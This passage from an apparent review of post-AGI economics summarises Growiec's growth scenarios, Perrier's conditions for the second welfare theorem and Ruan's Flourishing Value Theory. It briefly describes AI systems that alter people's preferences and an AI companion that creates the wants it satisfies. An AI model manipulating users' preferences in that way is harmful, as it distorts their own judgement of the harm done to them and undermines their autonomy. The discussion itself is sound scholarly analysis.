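Growiec uses the framework to describe four possible futures. If full automation is impossible, human thinking remains the bottleneck, and growth either slows or continues at a steady rate, depending on whether past discoveries make new ones harder. If full automation is possible, growth depends on how fast computing power accumulates. In the fourth future, a new kind of programmable hardware replaces today's computers, and growth depends on that hardware instead. Growiec and Prettner add that fully automating either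 production or research is enough to produce a singularity.

Growiec uses this framework to make a conditional forecast that transformative AI will probably make growth about ten times faster and push labour's share of income towards zero. The framework cannot show whether full automation is possible, and it does not change the assumptions about property, preferences or the number of competitors. Its predictions are close to those of economists who kept the old categories, so replacing the division between capital and labour, perhaps the most obviously outdated premise, does little to change their main results.

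### Welfare and value after AGI

Many proposals for sharing the gains from AI would hand out money or shares and leave the rest to markets. Economists can defend this approach with the second welfare theorem. Under this theorem, a government can reach any Pareto-efficient allocation of goods by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade, provided that preferences and technology meet certain mathematical conditions. An allocation is Pareto-efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) works out what else would have to be true for the theorem to hold in an economy where at least one AI system could act faster than institutions could check it.

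Perrier adds several conditions. Institutions must settle whose welfare counts and separately protect any right that no amount of goods could replace. They must also control how AI systems rewrite themselves and be able to verify that the result matches their plan. If an AI system ranks the same options differently in different settings, institutions need a stable rule for deciding which ranking matters.

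Some of these conditions are necessary because AI systems can be copied. If every AI system whose welfare counted received an equal payment from a public fund, an owner could collect more by running more copies. Much of this problem disappears if institutions count only people's welfare.

Perrier's condition against manipulation applies even if only people count. Someone living beside a polluting factory can judge how much the smoke bothers her, so a court can work out compensation. When an AI system changes what someone wants, it also changes the standard by which she judges the harm. She may sincerely report that she needs no compensation, and money can't correct the problem.

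The theorem gives conditions under which redistribution followed by trade would work. It contains no forecast of growth or wages, and it does not prove that redistribution fails when a condition is not met. Real economies have never met even the original conditions exactly, yet transfers have reduced poverty.

Ruan asks what economists should count as value. Flourishing Value Theory defines it as the lasting difference something makes to the ability of people and communities to live well, within social and environmental limits. Ruan argues that AGI could weaken four links that economists rely on. Production may no longer depend on human work, prices may become a worse guide to social benefit, satisfying people's preferences may no longer improve their lives, and greater output may not help them flourish. A free AI tutor could transform a child's education while adding almost nothing to GDP,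 and an AI companion that creates the wants it satisfies could add a lot to GDP while doing little to improve its users' lives.

The theory also includes critical thresholds, below which a gain in one area can't make up for a loss in another. An economy growing by 30 percent a year could therefore count as a failure if its people lost the power to direct their own lives. The theory has no equations and yields no forecast. Before a government could use it to choose between two ordinary policies, somebody would have to decide where the thresholds lie and how to weigh health against security or leisure.
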